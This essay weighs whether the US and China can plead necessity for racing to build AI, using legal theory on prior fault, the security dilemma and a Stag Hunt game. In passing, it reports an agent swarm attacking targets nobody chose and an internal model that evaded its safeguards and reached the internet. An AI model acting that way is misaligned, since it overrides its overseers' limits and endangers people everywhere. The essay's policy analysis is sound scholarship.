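# Can states plead necessity in an AI race they helped to start?

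## The question: excuses, prior fault and two rival states

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence, and people who speak for each country defend the pace of its AI work by citing the other's. The American argument is roughly that fast development is risky, but China will develop fast whatever Washington does, so an American slowdown would hand China the lead and leave the world no safer. This rival argument is a plea of necessity, a claim that an otherwise wrongful act was the only way to avert a grave danger. Many critics reply that Washington helped to push China to develop fast by cutting off its supply of advanced chips, launching national plans for AI dominance and describing AI development as a race. Critics can make the same reply to Chinese arguments for building fast, with the countries swapped. Whether people may plead necessity when they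 helped to create the danger is an old problem in criminal law and ethics, and it gets harder when the one pleading is a state.

The dispute became unusually public in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted AI companies to slow down together, and democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with China. Two of his main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported the call (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling journalists at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. He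 said America was leading China and "frankly I want to keep it that way" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

*US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a digest by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, relays Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who don't both aim to contain China. This is weak evidence of American motives, but it shows that Chinese state media present American policy as the threat China needs protection from.

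Some Western scholars doubt that China is racing at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that, judging by its public words and conduct, China does not yet appear bent on beating the United States to the most powerful forms of AI, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. These two objections are in tension. If China is not racing, the rival argument fails because there is no emergency, and nobody needs to ask who caused one. Blame matters only in a self-created predicament, where the danger is real when a state pleads necessity and that state helped to cause it.

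### The technology and the people who decide about it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Developers need specialised chips to train them on huge quantities of data, and more chips to run them for users. This computing power is called compute. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips, and a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Because there are so few suppliers, a government can try to slow a rival's AI development by blocking shipments of hardware.

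Many in the industry are aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match humans at most intellectual work. Superintelligence would far exceed them, perhaps by as much as people exceed frogs or fieldmice, as Rendall and colleagues put it. Experts disagree about when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here. Some writers believe that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest for good. The rival argument depends heavily on these prospects, because few people would speak of necessity if coming second meant only a weaker software industry.

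The US Commerce Department administers export controls, which limit the sale or rental abroad of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology. These powers reach further than their name suggests. In June 2026 the White House used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had no AI safety statute to use instead, as Garekar explains. China's cabinet, the State Council, issues the national plans for AI under the direction of the Communist Party. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI are also spending heavily. China's developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek, while Huawei designs chips meant to replace Nvidia's.

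Acceleration here means developing more capable AI faster, or with fewer safeguards, than a state would accept if it had no rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing the risks. These include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. On evidence up to December 2025, the report judged that existing systems could not yet cause such a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant abilities; Amodei's warning came nine months later. The danger would fall on people everywhere, including the billions whose governments are not in the race and have no say in how it goes.

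### What someone who pleads necessity is claiming

People accused of a wrong can either deny it or admit the act and offer a defence. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner starts from the question "Why did you hit him?" Someone who answers that the man was strangling them offers a justification, meaning that hitting him was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Someone who answers that the man had wound them up all afternoon until they lost their temper offers an excuse. They concede that the blow was wrong but ask others to see it as an understandable human reaction.

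Roughly, necessity is the claim that breaking a rule was the way to prevent something worse, and duress is the claim that somebody's threats left no reasonable alternative. Gardner classes duress as an excuse and thinks that necessity can be either a justification or an excuse. If a fire engine runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident, the driver may have acted rightly given the emergency, or only understandably under pressure. The answer may depend on details such as the engine's speed. Gardner adds that both kinds of defence come in degrees outside the courts.

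The distinction matters to a rival because some legal theorists hold that people may defend themselves against an excused assault but not a justified one. Applied to AI, this would mean that China has a weak complaint if American acceleration is the right response to China, but may be entitled to protect itself if the response is only understandable. The same would apply to the United States if China accelerated. A government that wants its rival to stand aside therefore needs a justification.

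The rival argument does not fit neatly under either duress or necessity. The pressure comes from another agent's choices, as in duress, but neither government has threatened to hurt the other unless it builds AI faster. Each fears where the other's programme will lead, which makes the rival look more like a hazard, as in necessity. Trump's remarks fit even less well, because someone who pleads necessity admits that the act would normally be wrong, whereas Trump called the safety worries "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. A president who sees no danger has nothing to justify, so the plea better fits officials and advisers who take the dangers seriously and would accept them anyway.

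International law has its own necessity plea for states. The glossary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a situation in which a state can protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril only by breaking international law. It distinguishes this from the defences that individuals may raise at a criminal trial. The legal plea also has a rule about states that contributed to their emergency.

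### The driver and the firebreak

Prior fault is earlier conduct by which someone helped to bring about the danger that they later cite in their defence. In *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences*, Jahangir, Child and Crombag distinguish this earlier conduct from the later act that needs defending. Criminal courts normally look only at the time of the later act, but they make exceptions so that people cannot stage an emergency and then plead it. In English law, for example, someone who joins a criminal gang usually cannot plead duress when the gang later forces them to commit a crime, provided that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk.

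In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, the American criminal lawyer Paul Robinson (1985) gives a simple case of this kind for necessity. A camper van with a defective muffler throws sparks and starts a forest fire, which heads for a town. To stop it, the driver burns a farmer's field as a firebreak. The town survives, but the farmer loses a crop and the driver faces a charge of arson. Robinson varies how the driver came to start the fire and asks how this affects the defense.

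Robinson thinks a driver who had no way of knowing about the muffler is no more to blame than a passer-by who lit the same firebreak. But when Robinson wrote, Colorado allowed the defence only to people whose own conduct had not helped to cause the situation, so even an innocent driver could lose it.

Suppose the driver had carelessly put off repairing the muffler. Several US states, including New York, withheld the defence from anyone at fault in causing the emergency, and Robinson asks what the person must have been at fault about. A driver can be careless about having a bad muffler, about the chance of a spark, about a spark starting a fire, about that fire threatening a town, or about the town's danger leaving no choice but to burn somebody's field. Each step is harder to foresee than the last, so a driver may be careless about the muffler without being careless about the field. A charge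 of recklessness against a government is ambiguous in the same way, since officials who should have expected a rival to protest did not necessarily have reason to expect it to start a crash programme.

In the worst version of the case, the driver hates the farmer and sets the forest alight on purpose, to have a respectable reason for burning the farm. Hardly anyone would let this driver go free. Even so, once the fire is moving towards the town, anyone there should still burn the field to make a firebreak. Robinson points out that if the law took the defence away, a farmer who valued the crop above the townspeople's lives could lawfully stop the burning. Robinson would treat making the firebreak as justified and punish the driver for lighting the forest fire. Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, agrees, and thinks that no theoretical puzzle remains once the two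 acts are judged separately.

Their solution works neatly for the driver partly because a fire, unlike a rival government, makes no decisions. The rival might have built the same AI programme for its own reasons. The driver also acts only twice, whereas two competing states act repeatedly, so each side's response to the last threat can become the next threat to the other. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma. Accelerating AI development can then be the emergency response in one round and the prior fault in the next.

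### Why a state is not a driver

The driver who neglected the muffler is the same person who lit the firebreak. But states outlast their governments, and the official who pleads necessity may have had no part in causing the emergency. Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and would presumably refuse to answer for much else that Biden did. Planners in Beijing, however, have to deal with the United States whoever is president. If fault did not pass from one administration to the next, a state could shed it by holding an election.

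States also act through many people and institutions. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission advises Congress and has no power to start such a programme, but foreign readers may mistake its recommendation for policy. Company chiefs also comment on policy, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has praised measures that "slow geopolitical rivals". The executive branch has been inconsistent too. Washington restricted chip exports to China and then loosened the rules several times, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not steadily pursued a race. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2026) records that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went through a bruising Senate hearing in early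 December 2026, amid a scandal over Chinese access to American chips. A state could add to a danger in this way without any official intending it or even noticing, and it is unclear whose knowledge should count when someone asks whether "the United States" was careless.

The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. The driver sacrifices one farmer's crop, and the farmer can be found and compensated. A government that accelerates AI development risks the safety of its own citizens and of foreigners who never voted for it, and no compensation could make good the worst outcomes. But a government also owes its citizens protection in a way that the driver does not owe it to the town. A private person may choose to accept a danger rather than impose one on others, whereas a president who accepted a lasting Chinese advantage would be accepting it on behalf of more than 300 million Americans.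 That makes the plea stronger coming from a president than from a private citizen.

### What the evidence has to settle

Critics suspect that three kinds of conduct helped create the threat each government now cites. Export controls may have strengthened China's self-reliance policy of replacing foreign technology, especially chips, with its own. National AI projects in either country may have given the other a reason to start or expand one. Talk of a race may have persuaded people in both governments that they were in one.

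Such a suspicion can be wrong in more than one way. The driver is hardly to blame if the forest was already burning when the camper came past, or if the sparks all landed on wet ground. The contribution test therefore consists of four questions about each suspected contribution. Did the earlier act change what the rival did, or when? Would the rival have done the same thing anyway? Could the officials responsible have foreseen the effect? Did they have a less provocative option?

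## The argument that a rival's AI programme makes acceleration necessary

Written out step by step, the rival argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival state will build AI that is dangerous, or that lets it dominate other countries, whatever this state does.
2. The rival getting there first would be worse than the extra risk that comes from this state's haste.
3. Only acceleration can stop the rival from getting there first.
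4. So this state may accelerate, even though that puts everyone at risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises only with an added moral rule, roughly that a state may endanger people without their consent if doing so prevents something worse.

Supporters who say a state may accelerate can mean two things. On the strong version, acceleration is justified, which requires the argument's premises to be true. On the weak version, it is only excused, because leaders had good reason to fear the rival or were under more pressure than most people could resist. The weak version needs less evidence but gives a government less freedom. A government with only an excuse should take a safer way out when one appears, so it can't turn down a workable deal with its rival and still claim it had no choice.

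### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

Both sides of the American dispute over slowing down used some form of this argument, including Amodei, who started the dispute. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had become so useful for building the next generation of AI that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wanted a joint slowdown, talks with China, and outside evaluators working inside every leading company. He said explicitly that none of this meant halting the training of new models.

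Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted and criticised in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He argues that Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that if they got away with it they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. So Amodei accepts the first two premises, but he doesn't think they justify going as fast as possible, since a country with a lead can use some of it for safety.

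Trump and his allies used the same fear of China to reject a slowdown. Trump accepted that guardrails were possible, Stanciuc reports, but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that wouldn't happen. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, quotes the House Speaker's warning on 13 September that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI. Two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium because it would lose its edge to China. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Johnson added that companies were free to slow down by themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, similarly said on X that a company scared by its own unreleased models should slow down and stop pretending it needed anyone's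 permission, Garekar reports.

These replies are hard to reconcile with the argument behind them. If slower American development would give China the lead, it would do so whether the government ordered it or the companies chose it. Perhaps Johnson and Sacks assumed that no company would slow down much while its competitors carried on, so it was safe to leave the choice to companies. Or perhaps they mainly objected to regulation and cited China because it was the most persuasive argument against it. Sacks did accuse Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

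Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position. Qi (2026), in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relays his view that AI labs should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that in May, when American and Chinese delegations discussed AI guardrails in Beijing, Bessent had called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing wanted to talk. On this view a lead gives bargaining power, so even someone who wants a negotiated slowdown has a reason to keep it. The evidence that the lead made China want to talk is Bessent's own statement, and he had an interest in making it.

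### The argument from Beijing's side

Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI.

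A Chinese version of the rival argument would be that the United States will use AI to hold China down, that American dominance would be worse than the risks of Chinese haste, and that only faster Chinese development can prevent that dominance. The commerce ministry's statement makes most of the first claim but neither of the others. Neither ministry said that containment forces China to go faster or take more risks.

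Chinese commentators went a little further. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told the Global Times that Americans always assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots and other physical machines at a Shenzhen institute, said that once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". That is a reason for a government to back its AI companies, but hardly a reason to relax safety rules. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) treats the "China AI threat" as American hype. So outsiders have to construct much of the Chinese plea of necessity themselves. Chinese officials may still believe it in private, but their public statements commit them to it less than Johnson's commit Washington.

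### What Washington uses it to excuse

American politicians have used the rival argument most often to defend looser safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their militaries. American policy has since taken the same approach, from the AI Action Plan of 2025 to a June 2026 order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

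The argument has also been used against state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban never became law, but Congress and the White House have kept returning to the idea. Amodei shares the supporters' fear of a Chinese lead but disagrees with them about state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes his view that any federal law should mostly be a floor and that states should be free to go further.

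Johnson also used this argument against international limits. He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, although he expected Trump and Xi Jinping to make commitments to each other. Abiri adds that Trump has threatened to leave international AI agreements and has pressed allies to deregulate as well.

Hardly anyone says openly that a rival's AI programme excuses the risk of losing control of AI. Trump denies that the risk exists. Amodei comes closer. He writes that good choices can make the risks very small but never zero, and that stopping would be wrong partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A recent incident illustrates the risk officials would be accepting. Lotz reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal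 model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

### Would China overtake the United States?

Some of the argument's weak points have nothing to do with who started the race. The first premise, for instance, has to mean that China could get to the decisive systems first, not just that it will go on developing AI, which nobody doubts. The online essay *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and discusses whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. It argues that the United States needs a deal with China only if China might otherwise overtake it.

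Estimates of the American lead over China look inconsistent. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Both may be right, since a few percent on a test where the top scores are close together can represent months of work. But if the leader keeps improving, a rival can stay half a year behind without being about to overtake it.

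The argument also depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. Amodei accuses Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they rely on this heavily, American acceleration speeds up China too, and an American slowdown would slow China somewhat. If they rely on it only a little, they would continue almost as before during an American halt, and would overtake the US if the halt lasted long enough. So the first premise is a good argument against a long American halt, but it gives little reason to avoid a delay of a few months.

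### Would a Chinese lead be worse than haste?

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks believe whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Some of them add that the winner's political system will shape the technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress in June 2025 that AI built in democracies would lead to better technology for all of humanity. Clark (2025) also thought powerful AI might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, which made the question urgent.

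Bauschard asks what the winner would be leading in. The United States might have the best model for hard mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. To make drones, a country with a high-scoring model still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as launching cyberattacks that its rival can neither detect nor recover from. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), similarly doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers.

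The obvious reply is that sufficiently advanced AI would also design the factories and do the engineering, so other kinds of national power would matter much less. Bauschard makes the essay's best point in response, asking why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. People who fear Chinese domination usually imagine that China would control its AI, while people who fear a loss of control imagine that nobody would. Amodei worries about both in the same essay. An American victory would protect the world from a reckless Chinese project only if the United States could then stop that project, and otherwise the world would have two dangerous programmes instead of one.

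Even if a Chinese lead would be terrible, the second premise depends on how that harm compares with the risks of haste. Suppose a catastrophic loss of control would be ten times as bad as Chinese dominance. Then American haste is worth it only if it cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by more than ten percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of catastrophe. For someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as human extinction, a cut of little more than one point would be enough. People who disagree about racing often disagree about this ratio, but they seldom state it. The right ratio may also depend on whose lives are at stake. An American might accept a small extra risk of catastrophe to avoid living under Chinese power, but it is less clear why a Nigerian or a Brazilian should, when the alternative for them is American power.

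### Spending a lead on safety

The best defence of racing is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country comfortably ahead can give up part of its lead to get safety right, while a country neck and neck with its rival has no such margin. Anthropic made a related case in a May 2026 essay on how the contest with China might look in 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in AI, that they already had a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task was to avoid squandering it.

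One objection is that the deadline has moved. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that Amodei wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic's later essay treated 2028 as the deciding year. This shift is a reason to be wary of claims that time is about to run out. The deadline moved by only a year or so, though, and AI progress did speed up sharply in 2026.

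In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turns this defence into a conditional policy. He still rejects stopping, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wants the United States to slow down and seek safety agreements with China while keeping export controls. American restraint then depends on restraining China too, either by agreement or by limiting its access to chips. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's answer to people who bring up China is that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

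If that is right, the third premise is false as stated, because acceleration isn't the only way to stay ahead and export controls provide much of the lead. The controls also matter to the plea as a whole, because critics suspect they have made China more determined to build its own chips.

Delaying a training run uses up much less of a lead than the length of the delay if research continues in the meantime. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between about a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would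 push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that applying this to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it and Amodei's figure for the lead are roughly right, the United States could impose the waiting period on its companies and still be ahead.

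Amodei's two gaps also suggest that the rival argument overlooks competition among American companies. These companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, so one that slows down alone loses ground to the others well before China catches up. They can use their lead over China to slow down only if they do so together. Amodei said in September that some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. A government that refuses this support and blames China for the racing is wrong about the first few months, when the pressure comes from other American companies.

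Lifland thinks the lead is much too short for what Amodei wants, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. They disagree about how hard the safety problem is. If another year of work would largely solve it, as Amodei hopes, a lead of six to twelve months is worth having and worth using to slow down. If it needs a decade of work, a lead won't give enough time to solve it, and racing to keep one achieves very little.

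### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Some critics argue that racing is a bad strategy even for a state that cares only about its own security. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make people want to race, above all that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that believed it was about to lose permanently would have a motive to attack first. Developers in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of their systems. A government that had superintelligence would endanger its own country's democracy.

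Bauschard applies the point about attack to the lead that Amodei wants to keep, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, strike at American interests or sabotage the American effort. The bigger the American lead, the more China might feel that it was running out of time to act. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the possibility weakens the idea that a long lead simply adds a margin of safety.

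Katzke and Futerman also think people have misread the contest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather that both held back, and races only because it fears the other will. They see superintelligence as a trust dilemma, because a state that wins the race and then loses control of its system has won nothing, so each state has a reason to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. This is persuasive as long as the leaders on both sides take the danger seriously. A president who thinks the risk of losing control is a hoax sees no drawback in winning, and so would want to race even if China stopped. Better verification of China's promises wouldn't change that, because the obstacle is what he believes about AI.

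Abiri disputes a different step, the claim that dropping safety rules gives a country an advantage. Dropping them makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow companies down, and the country ends up safer overall. On the first point, Abiri notes that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. On the second, companies report that well-designed rules can streamline their work, and Abiri argues that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. The comparison with cars may hold for audits and clear liability rules, but not for a waiting period, which is meant to slow companies down. Supporters of a waiting period therefore have to defend the delay itself.

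A state could instead try to negotiate limits with its rival. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States and China to use their talks in September to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Another think tank, IFP, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. It cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. None of this shows that Beijing would agree to limits or keep to them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also recommend cooperation, add that carefully designed deterrence may have to support it. But a state that says acceleration is the only way must have tried the alternatives or have good reason to think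 they would fail.

Lifland's proposal applies this literally. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party still seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would start again, as slowly as they could without losing. Something like the third premise might then be true, but it would justify only the speed needed to stay ahead.

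## How a state can help cause the threat it fears

The first premise of the rival argument is that the other state will build dangerous AI whatever this one does. Scholars of international relations have long had reason to doubt such premises, because two states that only want to be safe can frighten each other into arming, and each can then point to the other's weapons as proof that it was right to arm.

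### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups with no authority above them fear attack or domination by the others, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Nobody in such a world ever feels entirely safe, so the competition continues even if no one wanted it.

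Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the ways in which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows or avoiding dark streets. But Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and seize their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that Germany ran no comparable risk from the British fleet, since no naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. His argument overlooked the risk to Germany's colonies and merchant ships.

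Officials easily make Grey's mistake, because they know their own intentions and assume that everybody else does too. They then take a rival's objections as a sign of guilt. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and cited the Bible's line that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. An American official who regards chip controls as purely protective could interpret Chinese complaints the same way, and a Chinese official could do so with American complaints about Beijing's AI plans.

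### Why AI may make it worse

The dilemma is much worse in some periods than in others, and Jervis attributes this to two conditions. The first is that attacking is easier than defending. A state then has to spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and it can't wait for clear evidence of the rival's plans, because by then it may have lost. The second is that offensive and defensive preparations look alike, so a peaceful state buys the same weapons as an aggressor. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought any weapon could be either offensive or defensive, depending on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks many weapons are mainly one or the other. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade another country. When both conditions hold, the situation is "doubly dangerous", and Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this.

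European leaders in 1914 were wrong about the first condition. They expected quick victories for whoever attacked, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If they had known this, Jervis argues, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A false belief that attackers will win can therefore be enough to start a race.

Nobody knows whether AI will favour attackers. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think it could, for instance by helping to invent biological weapons. Another fear is that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every missile, which might leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist, replies that states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others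 expect spies to erase any country's lead in AI. But AI may also speed up its own development, quickly turning a small lead into a large one. Officials who believe this will think, as the generals did in 1914, that waiting is reckless, and the dilemma arises even if they are wrong.

There is better evidence that offensive and defensive AI look alike. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) notes that AI has both civilian and military uses, spreads across the whole economy and is hard to detect because it is digital. A satellite photo can identify a missile silo, but a photo of a data centre won't show whether the models inside design medicines, defend a power grid or look for ways to switch one off, and one model may do all three. Safety research is ambiguous too, because methods that make a model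 follow its owner's instructions more reliably would also make it a more reliable weapon.

The breadth of AI also limits the theory. Hatz reports that scholars tend not to consider competition in AI as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon. Companies build models mainly to sell them, and governments want economic growth, so both countries would be developing AI quickly even if neither feared the other. The security dilemma can explain only the extra speed, or the extra risk, that comes from fear.

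### Fear or ambition

The security dilemma describes rivals who would both settle for being safe, but some rivals want more. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two interpretations of a hostile rival. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, presents them as models with opposite advice.

In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival, hoping to improve its behaviour, but the punishment frightens or angers the rival, who behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with minor differences can reach the edge of war this way, and the remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions with the same hope, but the rival takes them as weakness and demands more, so the remedy is firmness. A rival that has learned to expect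 retreat may also ignore a serious warning later.

Both models apply to the argument over chips. Under the spiral model, export controls would make China more determined to catch up, while under the deterrence model, chip sales would teach Beijing that pressure works. The MIT notes add that concessions are riskier when they increase the rival's power to take more. This favours firmness on chips, which are a clear example if AI is as important as both governments think.

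The notes also give a psychological explanation for why governments overlook their part in a spiral. When people act aggressively, they tend to think that circumstances forced them to, and they assume the other side can see this, so they mistake its angry response for unprovoked malice. If this is right, a government's sincere belief that it did nothing to provoke its rival is poor evidence that it didn't.

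Better evidence is hard to get. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that if behaviour alone revealed the motive, the governments involved would have recognised it. Historians can read private records to see whether leaders were mainly afraid, whether they regretted the conflict, and whether they passed up easy chances to expand. They can also ask how the rival would have reacted to restraint. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that Moscow would answer Western concessions with further demands. Jervis adds that Stalin held back mainly where he expected strong Western opposition. Both points support the deterrence model for Stalin's Soviet Union.

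Some rivals fit neither model well. Henry Kissinger argued that revolutionary regimes disrupt the world because they are too insecure for anyone to reassure, so conciliation fails even though their motives are defensive. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misunderstanding. It distinguishes these from tragic spirals, which come from a real competition for security. In a tragic spiral, each government may understand the other perfectly and still be unable to trust whoever holds power there in ten years. More careful diplomacy can end a misunderstanding, so it is fair to blame a state that neglects diplomacy. It is much less clear what a state in a tragic spiral should have done differently.

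The historical method mostly can't be used for AI, because nobody outside the Chinese leadership can read its recent deliberations. The best substitutes are the timing of decisions, the reasons officials give each other in documents meant for domestic use, and what happens when one side eases its pressure.

### A game in which provocation matters

A simple game shows how one state's conduct can decide what the other does. China and the United States each choose between restraint and acceleration. Using invented numbers for easy arithmetic, suppose China's payoff is 4 if both restrain, 3 if only China accelerates, 1 if both accelerate and 0 if only China restrains. The American payoffs follow the same pattern. Jervis calls a game with this order of preferences a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

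China most prefers mutual restraint, but it has to guess what the United States will do. If China puts the probability of American acceleration at p, restraint is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average, and acceleration is worth 3 × (1 − p) + 1 × p. These are equal when p is one half, so China accelerates only if it thinks the United States is more likely than not to accelerate. If p is 0.4, restraint is worth 2.4 and acceleration 2.2, so China restrains itself.

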